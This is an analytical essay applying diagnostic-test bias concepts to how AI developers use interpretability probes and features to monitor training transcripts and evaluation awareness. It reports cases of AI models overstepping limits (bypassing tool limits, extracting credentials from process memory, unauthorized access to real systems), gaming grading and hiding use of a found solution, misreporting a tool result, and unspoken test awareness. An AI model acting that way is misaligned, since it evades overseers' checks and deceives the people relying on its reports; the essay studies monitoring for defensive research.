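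Anthropic published three of the transcripts found this way. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for files about how its work would be scored. It eventually found the grading criteria. In another, the model could not finish a browser task with the tools it had, so it opened the computer's application finder and ran commands from it. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active as it did so. In the third, the model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it considered doing this.

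In its account of the pipeline, Anthropic does not report reading any transcripts below the cutoff. The company also monitored the model's behavior during training in other ways, so reviewers may have seen some transcripts that the features did not flag. To estimate how much the features missed, someone would still have to record which of those transcripts fell below the cutoff and what reviewers found in them.

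### What the flagged transcripts can show

The published examples establish that these behaviors occurred, whatever the unread transcripts contain. Anyone can see from the text that the model looked for grading files or ran commands outside its tools, regardless of what the features mean.

It is harder to say how often a flag is right. Anthropic mentions many more examples but gives no counts of transcripts sampled, flagged or read. Even with those counts, the answer would depend on what counts as a flag. Suppose the features flag 1,000 transcripts, the automated steps leave 50 for people to read, and 40 of those contain real misbehavior. If the index test is the whole pipeline, its positive predictive value is 80%. If the index test is the activation cutoff alone, its positive predictive value could be as low as 4% if the other 950 transcripts were all harmless, or as high as 99% if they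 all contained misbehavior. Selective checking leaves predictive values unbiased only when reviewers choose at random among transcripts with the same test result, but these reviewers deliberately read the worst-looking clusters.

Nobody can calculate the sensitivity from such data, but a percentile cutoff does limit it. If a tool flags a fraction $f$ of transcripts and a fraction $p$ contain the problem, then

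$$\text{sensitivity} \le \frac{f}{p}$$

A feature that flags 1% of transcripts can therefore catch at most a fifth of the cases of a problem that occurs in 5% of transcripts. Using several features raises this limit. A calibration set with weaker activations than the training transcripts also raises it, because more than 1% of the training transcripts would then pass the cutoff.

Long transcripts are also more likely to be flagged, because a maximum over more tokens tends to be higher, so misbehavior in a short transcript may be more likely to go unread. The features that the researchers added by hand would complicate any later measurement of sensitivity. They noticed these features in transcripts that other investigations had already singled out, so flagging those transcripts again would be weak evidence of sensitivity.

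### Searching for problems and measuring a tool

Anthropic built the pipeline to find problems in training, and reading the most suspicious transcripts first is the sensible way to do that. In the earlier example of 2,000 transcripts, a reviewer finds 40 deceptive transcripts on average in 100 flagged ones, but only about 5 in 100 unflagged ones. Anthropic presents its examples as case studies and as evidence that monitoring activations can be useful, and they could be both even if the features miss most problems.

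Misses also matter less when one example leads to a general fix. Anthropic sometimes used the findings to correct problems in training. The missing deletion tool was a fault in a training scenario, and one flagged transcript is enough to reveal such a fault. Suppose a fault causes the same misbehavior in 50 transcripts and a feature has a 10% chance of flagging each one. If the chances are independent, the feature has a 99.5% chance of flagging at least one. The true probability is lower because transcripts from one scenario resemble each other, so a feature that misses one is more likely to miss the others. Even so, a pipeline's sensitivity can be much higher for faulty scenarios than for individual transcripts.

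Bias arises when someone treats the yield as a measure of accuracy, or treats a small yield as a sign that little went wrong. The temptation is greatest when a search finds nothing serious. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an argument of this general kind, claiming in part that, given the company's alignment assessment, its models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) that nobody has discovered.

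The strength of such an argument depends on how likely the assessment was to find the problem. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that a model was severely misaligned, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. If it detects such models 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it detects them 60% of the time, the chance falls to 4.3%, and at 20% it falls only to 8.2%. Anthropic's assessments include behavioral audits and outside testing as well as activation monitoring, so the claim doesn't depend on the features alone. The company also acknowledges in the report that some kinds of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than it expects. But monitoring training transcripts can add little reassurance until someone estimates how much it misses.

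### Wider monitoring in later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one later model, describes much broader monitoring. The researchers trained probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and evaluation awareness, and ran them on every transcript during most of post-training. A Claude-based pipeline again clustered and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and people read the most concerning ones.

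During that period, no transcript could be missed merely because it fell outside a sample. But running a probe on a transcript is different from checking the transcript, since the accuracy of the probe's score is in question. Anthropic does not mention reading a sample of low-scoring transcripts as part of this monitoring either.

In one of its findings, a probe for boredom unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which a coding agent had found the finished solution to its task in the project's version history. The task did not forbid looking there, but the agent used the solution and didn't mention this in its final report. Anthropic treats the case as reward hacking and doesn't say whether the reward-hacking probe had flagged it too. If it hadn't, that probe missed a case that was found only because an unrelated probe flagged it.

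The change in coverage also makes it unreliable to compare the two models by the number of problems found. A team that scores every transcript will probably find more problems than a team that samples occasionally, even if the newer model misbehaves less often.

For the November 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined one set of transcripts without first selecting from it. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed every transcript from the automated behavioral audit, a second model scored the investigator's findings from 1 to 10, and Anthropic reported the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Selective review doesn't bias this share, because low-scoring transcripts stay in the total. However, the audit transcripts come from staged scenarios, so the scores can't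 be used to estimate what a probe missed in training. The scores are also results from interpretability tools, so their accuracy would need a separate check.

### A text search that missed an incident

Anthropic has documented a serious miss in a search of transcript text rather than activations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

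The company found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It relied on an AI agent to do the searching, and the agent missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. Staff later noticed that set, which contained the fourth incident, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

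Claude's review left out the other 98% of transcripts, but the filter was reasonable because a model can't break into an outside system without connecting to it, and a connection will usually leave some trace of an address in the transcript. Activation cutoffs have no similar justification, because a model might deceive a user while the relevant feature is only weakly active.

Finding the four incidents again is modest evidence that the scan is sensitive. Even if they were a random sample of all incidents, a scan that detects 47% of incidents would find all four 5% of the time. The four incidents also came from tests built by one company, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble undiscovered incidents.

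Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in this search, which suggests that a developer could also afford to have it review several thousand chosen at random from those a probe left unflagged. People could then read part of this sample to see how often Claude's judgments are wrong.

### Labels based on the strongest activations

Selective checking can also occur earlier, when researchers decide what an SAE feature means and each case is a single token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that whoever labels a feature usually studies the examples that activate it most strongly.

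Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens. Of the 100 strongest activations, 95 occur in passages about deception, but only 30% of the other 9,900 do. Someone who reads the top 20 would see about 19 that involve deception and would reasonably label the feature "deception". The label fits only about 31% of all the tokens where the feature is active.

Reading some weaker activations would expose that problem, but not the passages about deception where the feature stays inactive, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call coverage gaps. To find those, a researcher has to start from passages about deception and check whether the feature activates.

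Studying only the strongest examples to choose a feature's label is part of building the test, so it is not yet partial verification bias. It becomes that bias if someone cites the same examples as evidence that the label is accurate. The feature's apparent precision is then based on the activations most likely to fit the label, and its misses are not counted.

The Mythos Preview pipeline had some protection against this. Contrastive pairs include texts without the concept, so they can expose a feature that is active both with and without it. The high cutoff limits flags to strong activations, where a label is most likely to fit, but it excludes weak, genuine activations along with doubtful ones. Anthropic does not say whether the features that researchers added from individual transcripts went through the contrastive step.

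### When the model's behavior decides what to examine

Many investigations work in the opposite order. A behavioral test turns up something odd, and researchers then use interpretability to explain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an example from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An automated behavioral audit had found that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was wrong or surprising. In one transcript, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

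The researchers then applied an NLA to the transcript. Its descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result. References to deception first appeared at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy without having planned to deceive. To test whether the model had relied on an answer it had already worked out, they used an attribution graph, which estimates how much individual SAE features contribute to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before it used the tool, and they outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's output.

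The NLA's output had no influence on which transcript the researchers examined, so this is not partial verification. The design is closer to a medical study that gives a new test to patients already known to have a disease. Such a study can estimate sensitivity if it has enough patients, but to estimate specificity it must also test people without the disease. A single transcript is not enough to estimate either. The behavioral audit also established only what the model reported, not what it intended.

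A larger analysis of Mythos Preview also lacks a comparison group. Anthropic collected transcripts from training and internal use in which the model had taken destructive or overeager actions. In one, the model lacked the credentials it needed to sign a code change and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Features that suggest some awareness of breaking rules or doing something unsafe were often active in these transcripts. To tell whether such features distinguish misbehavior from ordinary work, a researcher would also need to know how often they are active in harmless transcripts, including legitimate security tasks.

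To test whether the features influence the model, Anthropic cut transcripts off just before a destructive action, strengthened particular features, and let the model continue. Strengthening features related to transgression sometimes made the action more likely and sometimes made the model more cautious. This counts against flagging a transcript simply because these features are active. If a feature can make a model hold back, it is probably also active in some transcripts where the model considered a harmful action but did not take it.

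Transcripts found through behavior could still help measure what a monitor misses. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran its NLA investigation on concerning transcripts flagged by the probes and on misaligned transcripts from other sources. The share of transcripts from other sources that scored above the probes' cutoff would estimate the probes' sensitivity, using cases found without the probes. Anthropic's account of the monitoring does not include this figure. The estimate would apply only to misbehavior that other methods can find, whereas a probe is most valuable when the model's behavior shows no sign of a problem.

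### A second check for suspected lies only

Selective checking can also affect the labels used to train and test a detector. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labeled responses from open-weight models in 12 kinds of situation that encourage lying. They asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer as its belief. They then asked again under pressure, for example by telling the model to protect a client's reputation. If the two answers conflicted, they treated the response as a candidate lie. GPT-5, acting as a judge with access to the correct answers, reviewed the candidates to remove borderline ones. About 25% of the labels changed.

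The researchers built the detectors by fine-tuning language models to judge whether a response was a lie. The detectors used the text of a conversation rather than activations, but the labeling problem would be the same for a probe. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lies seen in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

This is an imperfect reference standard in which only the labels of candidate lies could be corrected. Candidate lies got a second check, and Hopkins and colleagues do not report a similar check of the other responses. This differs from partial verification because the selection depended on a contradiction between two answers, which the researchers established without using the detector, and because the unchecked responses stayed in the data with their original labels. However, Hopkins and colleagues also describe GPT-5's labels as replacing the original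 ones in their main experiments, so the judge may have reviewed the other responses too, in which case there was no selective checking.

For example, suppose 300 of 1,000 responses are lies. The contradiction rule picks out 240 of the lies and 80 truthful responses, and a perfect judge then removes the 80 truthful ones. The detector being judged flags 80% of lies and 10% of truthful responses, and its errors are unrelated to the rule's errors.

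| Labels used to judge the detector | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction rule alone | 62.5% | 83.8% |
| Contradiction rule, with candidates rechecked | 80.0% | 84.5% |
| True status of every response | 80.0% | 90.0% |

Rechecking the candidates corrects the sensitivity but barely changes the specificity, because 60 lies still count as truthful responses. Each one the detector flags counts as a false alarm.

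The bias changes direction if the detector tends to miss the same lies as the contradiction rule. For instance, a model that gives the same false answer both times would appear to believe it. If the detector catches only 12 of the 60 hidden lies, its true sensitivity is 68%, but its apparent sensitivity is still 80%. Its apparent specificity is now 89%, close to the true value, so nothing in the results would suggest a problem.

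Hopkins and colleagues have a related worry about the remaining labels. A model may change its answer under pressure because it was unsure, and a detector trained on such examples may learn to recognize agreement instead of lying. The labels were least stable in a category they call self-sycophancy, which tests whether a model judges a message differently when it is presented as the model's own. The judge's review left 46% of these labels unstable. The judge and a human annotator agreed on about four in five of 65 examples from other categories, but the researchers give no human comparison for self-sycophancy.

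The same data would have a real partial verification problem if the contradiction rule were the index test and GPT-5 the reference standard. If GPT-5 reviewed only the candidates and the 25% refers to them, it confirmed about 75% of the rule's flags. The rule's sensitivity would remain unknown, because nobody would have checked the responses in which the model's two answers agreed.

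## How a reference standard that contains the tool distorts accuracy

In the extreme case of incorporation bias, a researcher defines a transcript as deceptive whenever the tool flags it. Of the 2,000 transcripts in the running example, the 300 flagged ones count as deceptive and the other 1,700 as honest, so sensitivity and specificity are both 100%. These figures don't measure the tool's accuracy, because coin tosses would also score 100% if the researcher used them as the labels.

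Real studies usually mix the test's result with other evidence. Kohn and colleagues cite a study that reported how well troponin T, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, predicts major cardiac events. Those events included heart attacks, which the investigators defined by a raised troponin T level, though they were mainly evaluating a different protein.

### Two composite standards

A composite reference standard is a fixed rule that combines the results of two or more tests into one verdict. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) describes two basic rules: a case counts as having the condition if any test is positive, or only if all are. Combining tests is reasonable when no single test is good enough. Researchers evaluating a rapid test for trichomoniasis, a parasitic infection, counted patients as infected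 if either microscopy or a culture was positive, because culture alone probably misses some infections. The rapid test was not part of the rule, so there was no incorporation.

Suppose auditors also have behavioral evidence of deception, such as a contradiction between two of the model's answers. This evidence appears in 50% of deceptive transcripts and 5% of honest ones, and these rates are the same whether or not the tool flagged the transcript.

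| Tool | Behavioral evidence | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Present | 60 | 9 |
| Flagged | Absent | 60 | 171 |
| Unflagged | Present | 40 | 81 |
| Unflagged | Absent | 40 | 1,539 |

If either positive result counts as deception, all 180 of the tool's false positives become true positives, because a flag is now enough for a transcript to count as deceptive. Of the 80 deceptive transcripts that the tool missed, 40 show no behavioral evidence either and become true negatives. The behavioral evidence also wrongly indicates deception in 81 honest transcripts that the tool correctly left unflagged, so these become false negatives. Sensitivity is now 300/421, or 71%, and specificity is 100%.

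If the standard requires both a flag from the tool and behavioral evidence, 60 of the tool's 120 true positives become false positives because they lack behavioral evidence. Nine of its false positives become true positives. All 80 misses become true negatives, since no unflagged transcript can count as deceptive. Measured sensitivity is 69/69, or 100%, and measured specificity is 1,700/1,931, or 88%, slightly below the true 90%.

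Incorporation distorts predictive values, although random checking within each row does not. The positive predictive value is actually 40%, but it appears to be 100% under the first rule and 23% under the second.

A useless tool also scores well against these standards. Suppose a second tool flags 300 transcripts at random, which gives it a true sensitivity of 15% and a specificity of 85%. Each composite standard below includes the flags of the tool being judged.

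| Reference standard | Real tool: sensitivity | Real tool: specificity | Random flags: sensitivity | Random flags: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True status | 60% | 90% | 15% | 85% |
| Behavioral evidence alone | 36% | 87% | 15% | 85% |
| Either positive | 71% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Both positive | 100% | 88% | 100% | 86% |

Behavioral evidence alone is a poor standard that makes the real tool look worse than it is, but it still shows a clear difference between the two tools. The difference nearly disappears under the composite standards.

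### When the measures rise and when they fall

Kohn and colleagues give the usual rule that incorporation raises both sensitivity and specificity. The Catalog of Bias, an online reference work, states more cautiously that they may be "falsely raised (or lowered)". Which description is right depends on the comparison.

Under these two rules, neither measure can fall when the tool is added to the standard. When the auditors add the tool to the behavioral evidence under the "either" rule, the only change is that the 231 transcripts the tool flagged without behavioral support turn from false positives into true positives. Under the "both" rule, the only change is that the 121 unflagged transcripts with behavioral evidence turn from false negatives into true negatives. If the behavioral evidence were perfect, the standard without the tool would match the truth, and the usual rule would hold.

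Errors in the behavioral evidence can outweigh the advantage the tool gains from being part of the reference standard. Under the "either" rule, apparent sensitivity falls below the true 60% if the behavioral evidence appears in more than about 10% of honest transcripts. If it appears in 15% of them, apparent sensitivity is 51%. Under the "both" rule, apparent specificity exceeds the true 90% only if the behavioral evidence appears in more than about 85% of deceptive transcripts.

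This matters when a test does badly despite incorporation. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, discuss a study of children with shunts, tubes that drain fluid from around the brain. The index tests were X-rays and CT scans, and the reference standard was a neurosurgeon's decision to operate on the shunt. The surgeons undoubtedly used the images when deciding, yet the images were still fairly poor at detecting faulty shunts. Worster and Carpenter therefore conclude that the true accuracy is probably even worse and that the bias hardly affects the study's message. Kohn and colleagues reason the same way. The argument is sound if the surgeons rarely operated on working shunts for other reasons. If they often did, those children would count as cases the images missed, and sensitivity could look too low.

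Researchers can undo incorporation if they have recorded the components separately. Naaktgeboren and colleagues recommend reporting how many participants had each combination of component results, which would let a reader remove the index test from the rule. In the example, that leaves the behavioral evidence alone, with an apparent sensitivity of 36% and specificity of 87%. If its accuracy is known and its errors are independent of the tool's, the researcher can go further. Of the 300 flagged transcripts, 69 show behavioral evidence. If $x$ of the 300 are deceptive, then

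$$0.50x + 0.05(300 - x) = 69$$

which gives $x = 120$. The same calculation for the 121 unflagged transcripts with behavioral evidence gives 80 misses, so sensitivity is 60% again.

No such calculation is possible when a tool's result is already part of someone's overall judgment. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, a review of a technique from traditional Chinese medicine, found that the syndrome definitions used as reference standards included the tongue signs under evaluation, or did not clearly exclude them. It concludes that no adjustment in a pooled analysis can restore independence between the signs and the standards.

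### Reviewers who know the tool's result

Kohn and colleagues count unblinded review as incorporation, but *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to sources of bias, treats it separately as diagnostic review bias.

Suppose a reviewer working alone would label every transcript correctly, but with the tool's output in view adopts its label in a quarter of the cases where it is wrong. The reviewer then labels 45 of the 180 false positives as deceptive and 20 of the 80 misses as honest. Sensitivity appears to be 165/225, or 73%, and specificity 1,640/1,775, or 92%. If the reviewer adopts the tool's label in half of those cases, sensitivity appears to be 84% and specificity 95%. Both measures rise, as the usual rule predicts, because the reviewer's only errors come from the tool.

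A flag may also affect how hard the reviewer looks. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that a positive result can prompt a more careful search for disease. Suppose a reviewer never mistakes an honest transcript for a deceptive one, but recognizes 90% of the deceptive transcripts that were flagged and only 50% of those that were not. The tool's sensitivity appears to be 108/148, again 73%, while its specificity stays at about 90%. Every transcript labeled deceptive is deceptive, so rereading those transcripts would not expose the problem.

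Experiments with radiologists suggest that the influence can be large. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. These figures include no comparison with unaided reading, so they do not show how often readers abandoned a correct opinion of their own. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the system was simulated.

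AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another experiment, in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram was negative. The readers also spent less time looking at the cancers. Unflagged transcripts would be a particular concern if people reviewing AI transcripts responded the same way, but neither experiment tested such reviewers.

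The same reviewers can provide a sound standard for one test and a contaminated one for another. The cardiologists in the heart failure study saw the chest X-rays but did not know the result of the blood test being evaluated, so their diagnoses could still serve as a standard for that test. Similarly, if auditors have read an NLA's descriptions but not a probe's scores, their judgments are contaminated as a standard for the NLA but not for the probe.

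Kohn and colleagues point out that a study using the treating doctor's diagnosis as its standard measures how well the test predicts what doctors will conclude, rather than the test's accuracy. If auditors read a tool's output before deciding whether a model has a hidden objective, comparing the tool with their decision likewise measures how much the output influenced them.

### Sobriety tests and drug impairment

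In the United States, police officers trained as drug recognition experts examine drivers who may be impaired by drugs. Prosecutors often cite two studies from the 1980s as evidence that these examinations are accurate, and the officers' training manual adds a third from 1994. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) checked all three against a standard list of questions about bias and found incorporation bias in each.

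In these examinations, the police take a driver's failure on a sobriety test, such as standing on one leg, as proof of impairment. A breath test rules out alcohol as the cause, and the officer rules out illness. The officer then predicts which type of drug the driver has taken, and a laboratory tests the driver's blood or urine. If the laboratory finds a drug of that type, the police take the match as confirming that the driver was impaired.

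None of the three studies measured driving performance or impairment separately, and none considered how often sober people fail the sobriety test. Kane therefore concludes that this test served as both the index test and the reference standard for impairment.

Whether the criticism holds depends on what the studies are meant to show. If they are meant to show only that officers can tell which drug someone has taken, the sobriety test isn't part of the reference standard, because two of the studies used laboratory tests and the third used a record of what volunteers had received. If they are meant to show that officers can identify impaired drivers, the laboratory result is not enough, because traces of a drug can remain for hours or days after its effects have worn off. The only evidence of impairment is then the officer's own examination.

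A correct prediction of the drug also does not show that the officer detected impairment. In the 1994 study, officers made 682 drug predictions and recorded 434 admissions of drug use, so many drivers may have told the officer what they had taken. Kane reviewed the studies alone and has testified as an expert on sobriety tests in a few criminal cases, for free or a nominal fee. But the circularity is visible in the design of the studies and does not depend on Kane's judgment of the finer points.

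A later trial used standards that did not depend on the sobriety tests. In *Evaluation of Field Sobriety Tests for Identifying Drivers Under the Influence of Cannabis*, Marcotte, Umlauf and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 184 cannabis users to smoke cannabis or a placebo. Officers who did not know which participants had received the drug judged 81% of the cannabis group and 49% of the placebo group impaired. As a test for exposure to the drug, the sobriety tests therefore had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 51%. If failing them had defined impairment, the 31 placebo participants who failed would have counted as correct detections.

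Because a person can be exposed to cannabis without being impaired, Marcotte and colleagues also compared the officers' judgments with driving simulator results that the officers had not seen. Sensitivity was again 81%, but specificity was only 36%. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the whole police procedure, since the trial covered only cannabis and left out driver interviews and observation of driving on the road.

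### Problems that resemble incorporation

A researcher can check whether a reference standard depends on a tool by imagining a different tool output for one case, with the model, the transcript and all other evidence unchanged. If the reference label could change, the standard depends on the tool. Both composite standards above depend on the tool in this way, and so does a reviewer whom the tool's output can sway. In the police studies, changing the result of the sobriety test could change whether a driver counted as impaired, but not which drugs the laboratory found.

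The test also exposes discrepant analysis, a less obvious practice in which researchers reexamine only the cases where the index test and the reference standard disagree. Suppose auditors start with the behavioral evidence as their standard, compare it with the tool's results, then reopen the 352 transcripts where the two disagree and label those perfectly, correcting 141 labels. They never reopen the 40 deceptive transcripts that both the tool and the behavioral evidence missed, or the 9 honest ones that both got wrong. The tool's sensitivity therefore appears to be 129/169, or 76%, instead of 60%. Naaktgeboren and colleagues strongly discourage the practice because it can only increase agreement.

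In differential verification, the tool's output can also change a case's label, because a flag can change which standard is used to check the case. In partial verification, the output instead affects whether a case has a label at all, as long as the researcher doesn't assume that unchecked cases are clean.

**Shared errors.** As with the two whooping cough tests, a reference standard can share the tool's mistakes without using its output. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of the studies, the reference standard was a person's reading of the same image that the AI had analyzed. The review found no description of the AI's output influencing those readings, so a different output would not have changed the labels. But both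 the AI and the person will miss a lesion that the image does not show.

In one series of human remains, a single digital X-ray revealed only 27% of the disease that examination of the tissue confirmed. Alkhattab and Bokhary consider an AI that merely reproduces human readings of such X-rays, with a reported sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 98%. It would find 90% of the disease that the reader sees and, through its false alarms, 2% of the rest:

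$$0.90 \times 0.27 + 0.02 \times 0.73 \approx 0.26$$

So its sensitivity to the disease itself would be about 26%. They present this as a scenario rather than a correction, because a real AI might detect some lesions that people miss.

Errors that the tool shares with the reference standard can inflate its measured accuracy as much as incorporation does. Suppose a language-model judge has the same 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity as the behavioral evidence, but the tool flags every transcript the judge calls deceptive. Measured against the judge, the tool has 100% sensitivity and 94% specificity, even though the judge never sees the tool's output. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a milder constructed example, in which a correlation of 0.4 between two tests in infected patients raises apparent sensitivity from 80% to 96%.

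Hiding the tool's output from the reviewer therefore prevents incorporation bias but not shared error. To reduce shared error, the reviewer needs information that the tool did not have. Auditors who use an NLA to judge a probe have the same reason for caution, since both tools may read the same activations.

**Reuse of data.** Researchers can also choose a tool because it performs well on certain cases and then report its accuracy on those same cases. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping". The labels may be correct and independent of the tool's output, but the choice of tool depends on the labels.

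Suppose a researcher has 10 deceptive and 10 honest transcripts and searches an SAE dictionary of 16,384 features for the one that best separates them. Even if every feature were worthless and active on each transcript with probability one half, on average about three would classify at least 18 of the 20 correctly. The best one would appear at least 90% accurate, but it would be right only half the time on new transcripts. Blinding the person who labeled the transcripts would not change this. The researcher has to test the chosen feature on transcripts that were not used to choose it.

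## Findings for which the tool is the only evidence

Some claims about a model have no reference standard, such as the claim that it suspects it is being tested but never says so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported such unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 but acknowledged that nobody can observe the model's true belief. Treating the NLA's output as the truth would be the extreme form of incorporation bias.

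The researchers checked other findings from the same work against outside evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and NLA descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples in the training data. There is no such record of a model's hidden suspicion that it is being tested, so the researchers had to support that claim in other ways.

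### Unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

In one run of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. NLA descriptions of the same transcript included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To see how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their any-one-of-fifty rule to seven alignment evaluations and nine capabilities evaluations. The hard part was getting the grader to distinguish descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe a format. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness because GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions, but "Indian chemistry exam format" did not.

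For comparison, the researchers ran the rule on 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's coding tool. It flagged 2 (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat 4% as an approximate noise floor. The rule flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model did not mention a test in any transcript. The model mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail evaluation.

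Two transcripts out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% doesn't stand out from ordinary use. A deeper problem is that the NLA may have described the two flagged conversations correctly, since they were about evaluations. The error would then be in treating an activation about evaluations as a sign that the model thought it was in one.

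An earlier measurement on Claude Mythos Preview dealt with part of this problem. Anthropic had a language model remove audit transcripts whose scenario openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring, then applied the NLA's description-writing half to one token at the start of each of Mythos Preview's turns. The descriptions indicated awareness of being evaluated in about 7.6% of the remaining turns, and most of this awareness was unspoken. In 465 coding transcripts from internal use, they indicated it in 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.3%). Anthropic cautions that the false-alarm rate could be higher in real high-stakes situations, which are rare in ordinary coding work.

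### What 97% agreement validates

A flag reflects what the model believes only if the belief leaves a trace in the activation, the NLA describes that trace correctly, and the grader classifies the description correctly. The 97% agreement on hand-graded descriptions tests only the grader's classification. If the NLA had made up a reference to a test, the grader and the researchers would all have marked the description as aware, and the error would have counted as agreement.

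Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which more training did not reduce. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were true more often than isolated ones. The first pattern is somewhat reassuring for "This is a test", because it is a theme. But the researchers could only check claims about the model's input text, and the same pattern may not hold for claims about the model's thoughts.

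The agreement figure also applies to single descriptions, while the rule uses 50 per transcript. If a grader wrongly marked 3% of ordinary descriptions as aware, and its errors were independent, the rule would flag 78% of ordinary transcripts. The rule flagged only 4% of the coding transcripts, which on the same assumption means about one false alarm in 1,200 descriptions. The coding transcripts are better evidence about false alarms than the hand-grading, because they tested the NLA and the grader together.

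### Three manipulations with predicted effects

To address the circularity objection, the researchers varied conditions in ways that should make the model more or less likely to believe it was being tested. They then checked whether the NLA-measured rate changed as predicted.

The comparison of evaluations with ordinary use was one such manipulation. Besides coding transcripts, it included user conversations flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around the model's safety training. These flagged conversations look more like alignment tests. Rates on the ordinary transcripts were low but not zero.

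The researchers also steered the model, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations as it runs. The direction was the difference between activations on a prompt stating that the model is being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement. Adding a small amount of it raised the NLA-measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate, even on multiple-choice benchmarks where the model never mentioned a test. They also reanalyzed nine alignment evaluations from the pre-release audit. Six had almost no awareness to suppress, and on the other three both the NLA-measured and spoken rates fell steadily as they subtracted more of the direction.

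Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. A GPQA chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The NLA-measured rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise.

These predictions would have failed if the NLA mentioned tests at random. The results are weaker evidence against an NLA that responds to exam-like wording, because rewriting a prompt changes its wording as well as its realism, and evaluations are worded differently from ordinary conversations. A useful control would be real requests that look like exams, such as homework questions that a student has pasted in. If the NLA described those as tests of the model, its results on benchmarks would be hard to interpret.

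Steering doesn't change the prompt, but adding the direction puts information about testing into the activations that the NLA reads, so a working NLA should mention tests whether or not the model already suspected one. Subtracting the direction is more informative, because the drop in mentions of tests suggests that the original descriptions depended on something already in the activations. It is less certain what that was, since Anthropic notes in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that subtracting or adding a similar direction may also affect how friendly and conversational the model is.

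### From a direction to a rate

The researchers claim only that the NLA-measured rate and the model's belief move in the same direction. A simple formula shows why the rate itself can't be read as a prevalence. Let $p$ be the share of transcripts in which the model really suspects a test, $s$ the rule's sensitivity and $f$ its false positive rate. The measured rate is

$$m = sp + f(1-p)$$

Suppose the rule flags 20% of the transcripts in an evaluation and its false positive rate $f$ is 4%. If its sensitivity $s$ is 100%, the model suspects a test in about 17% of transcripts. If $s$ is 30%, the share is about 62%, and if $s$ is 20%, it is 100%. The three manipulations don't determine $s$, so their results are consistent with all three shares.

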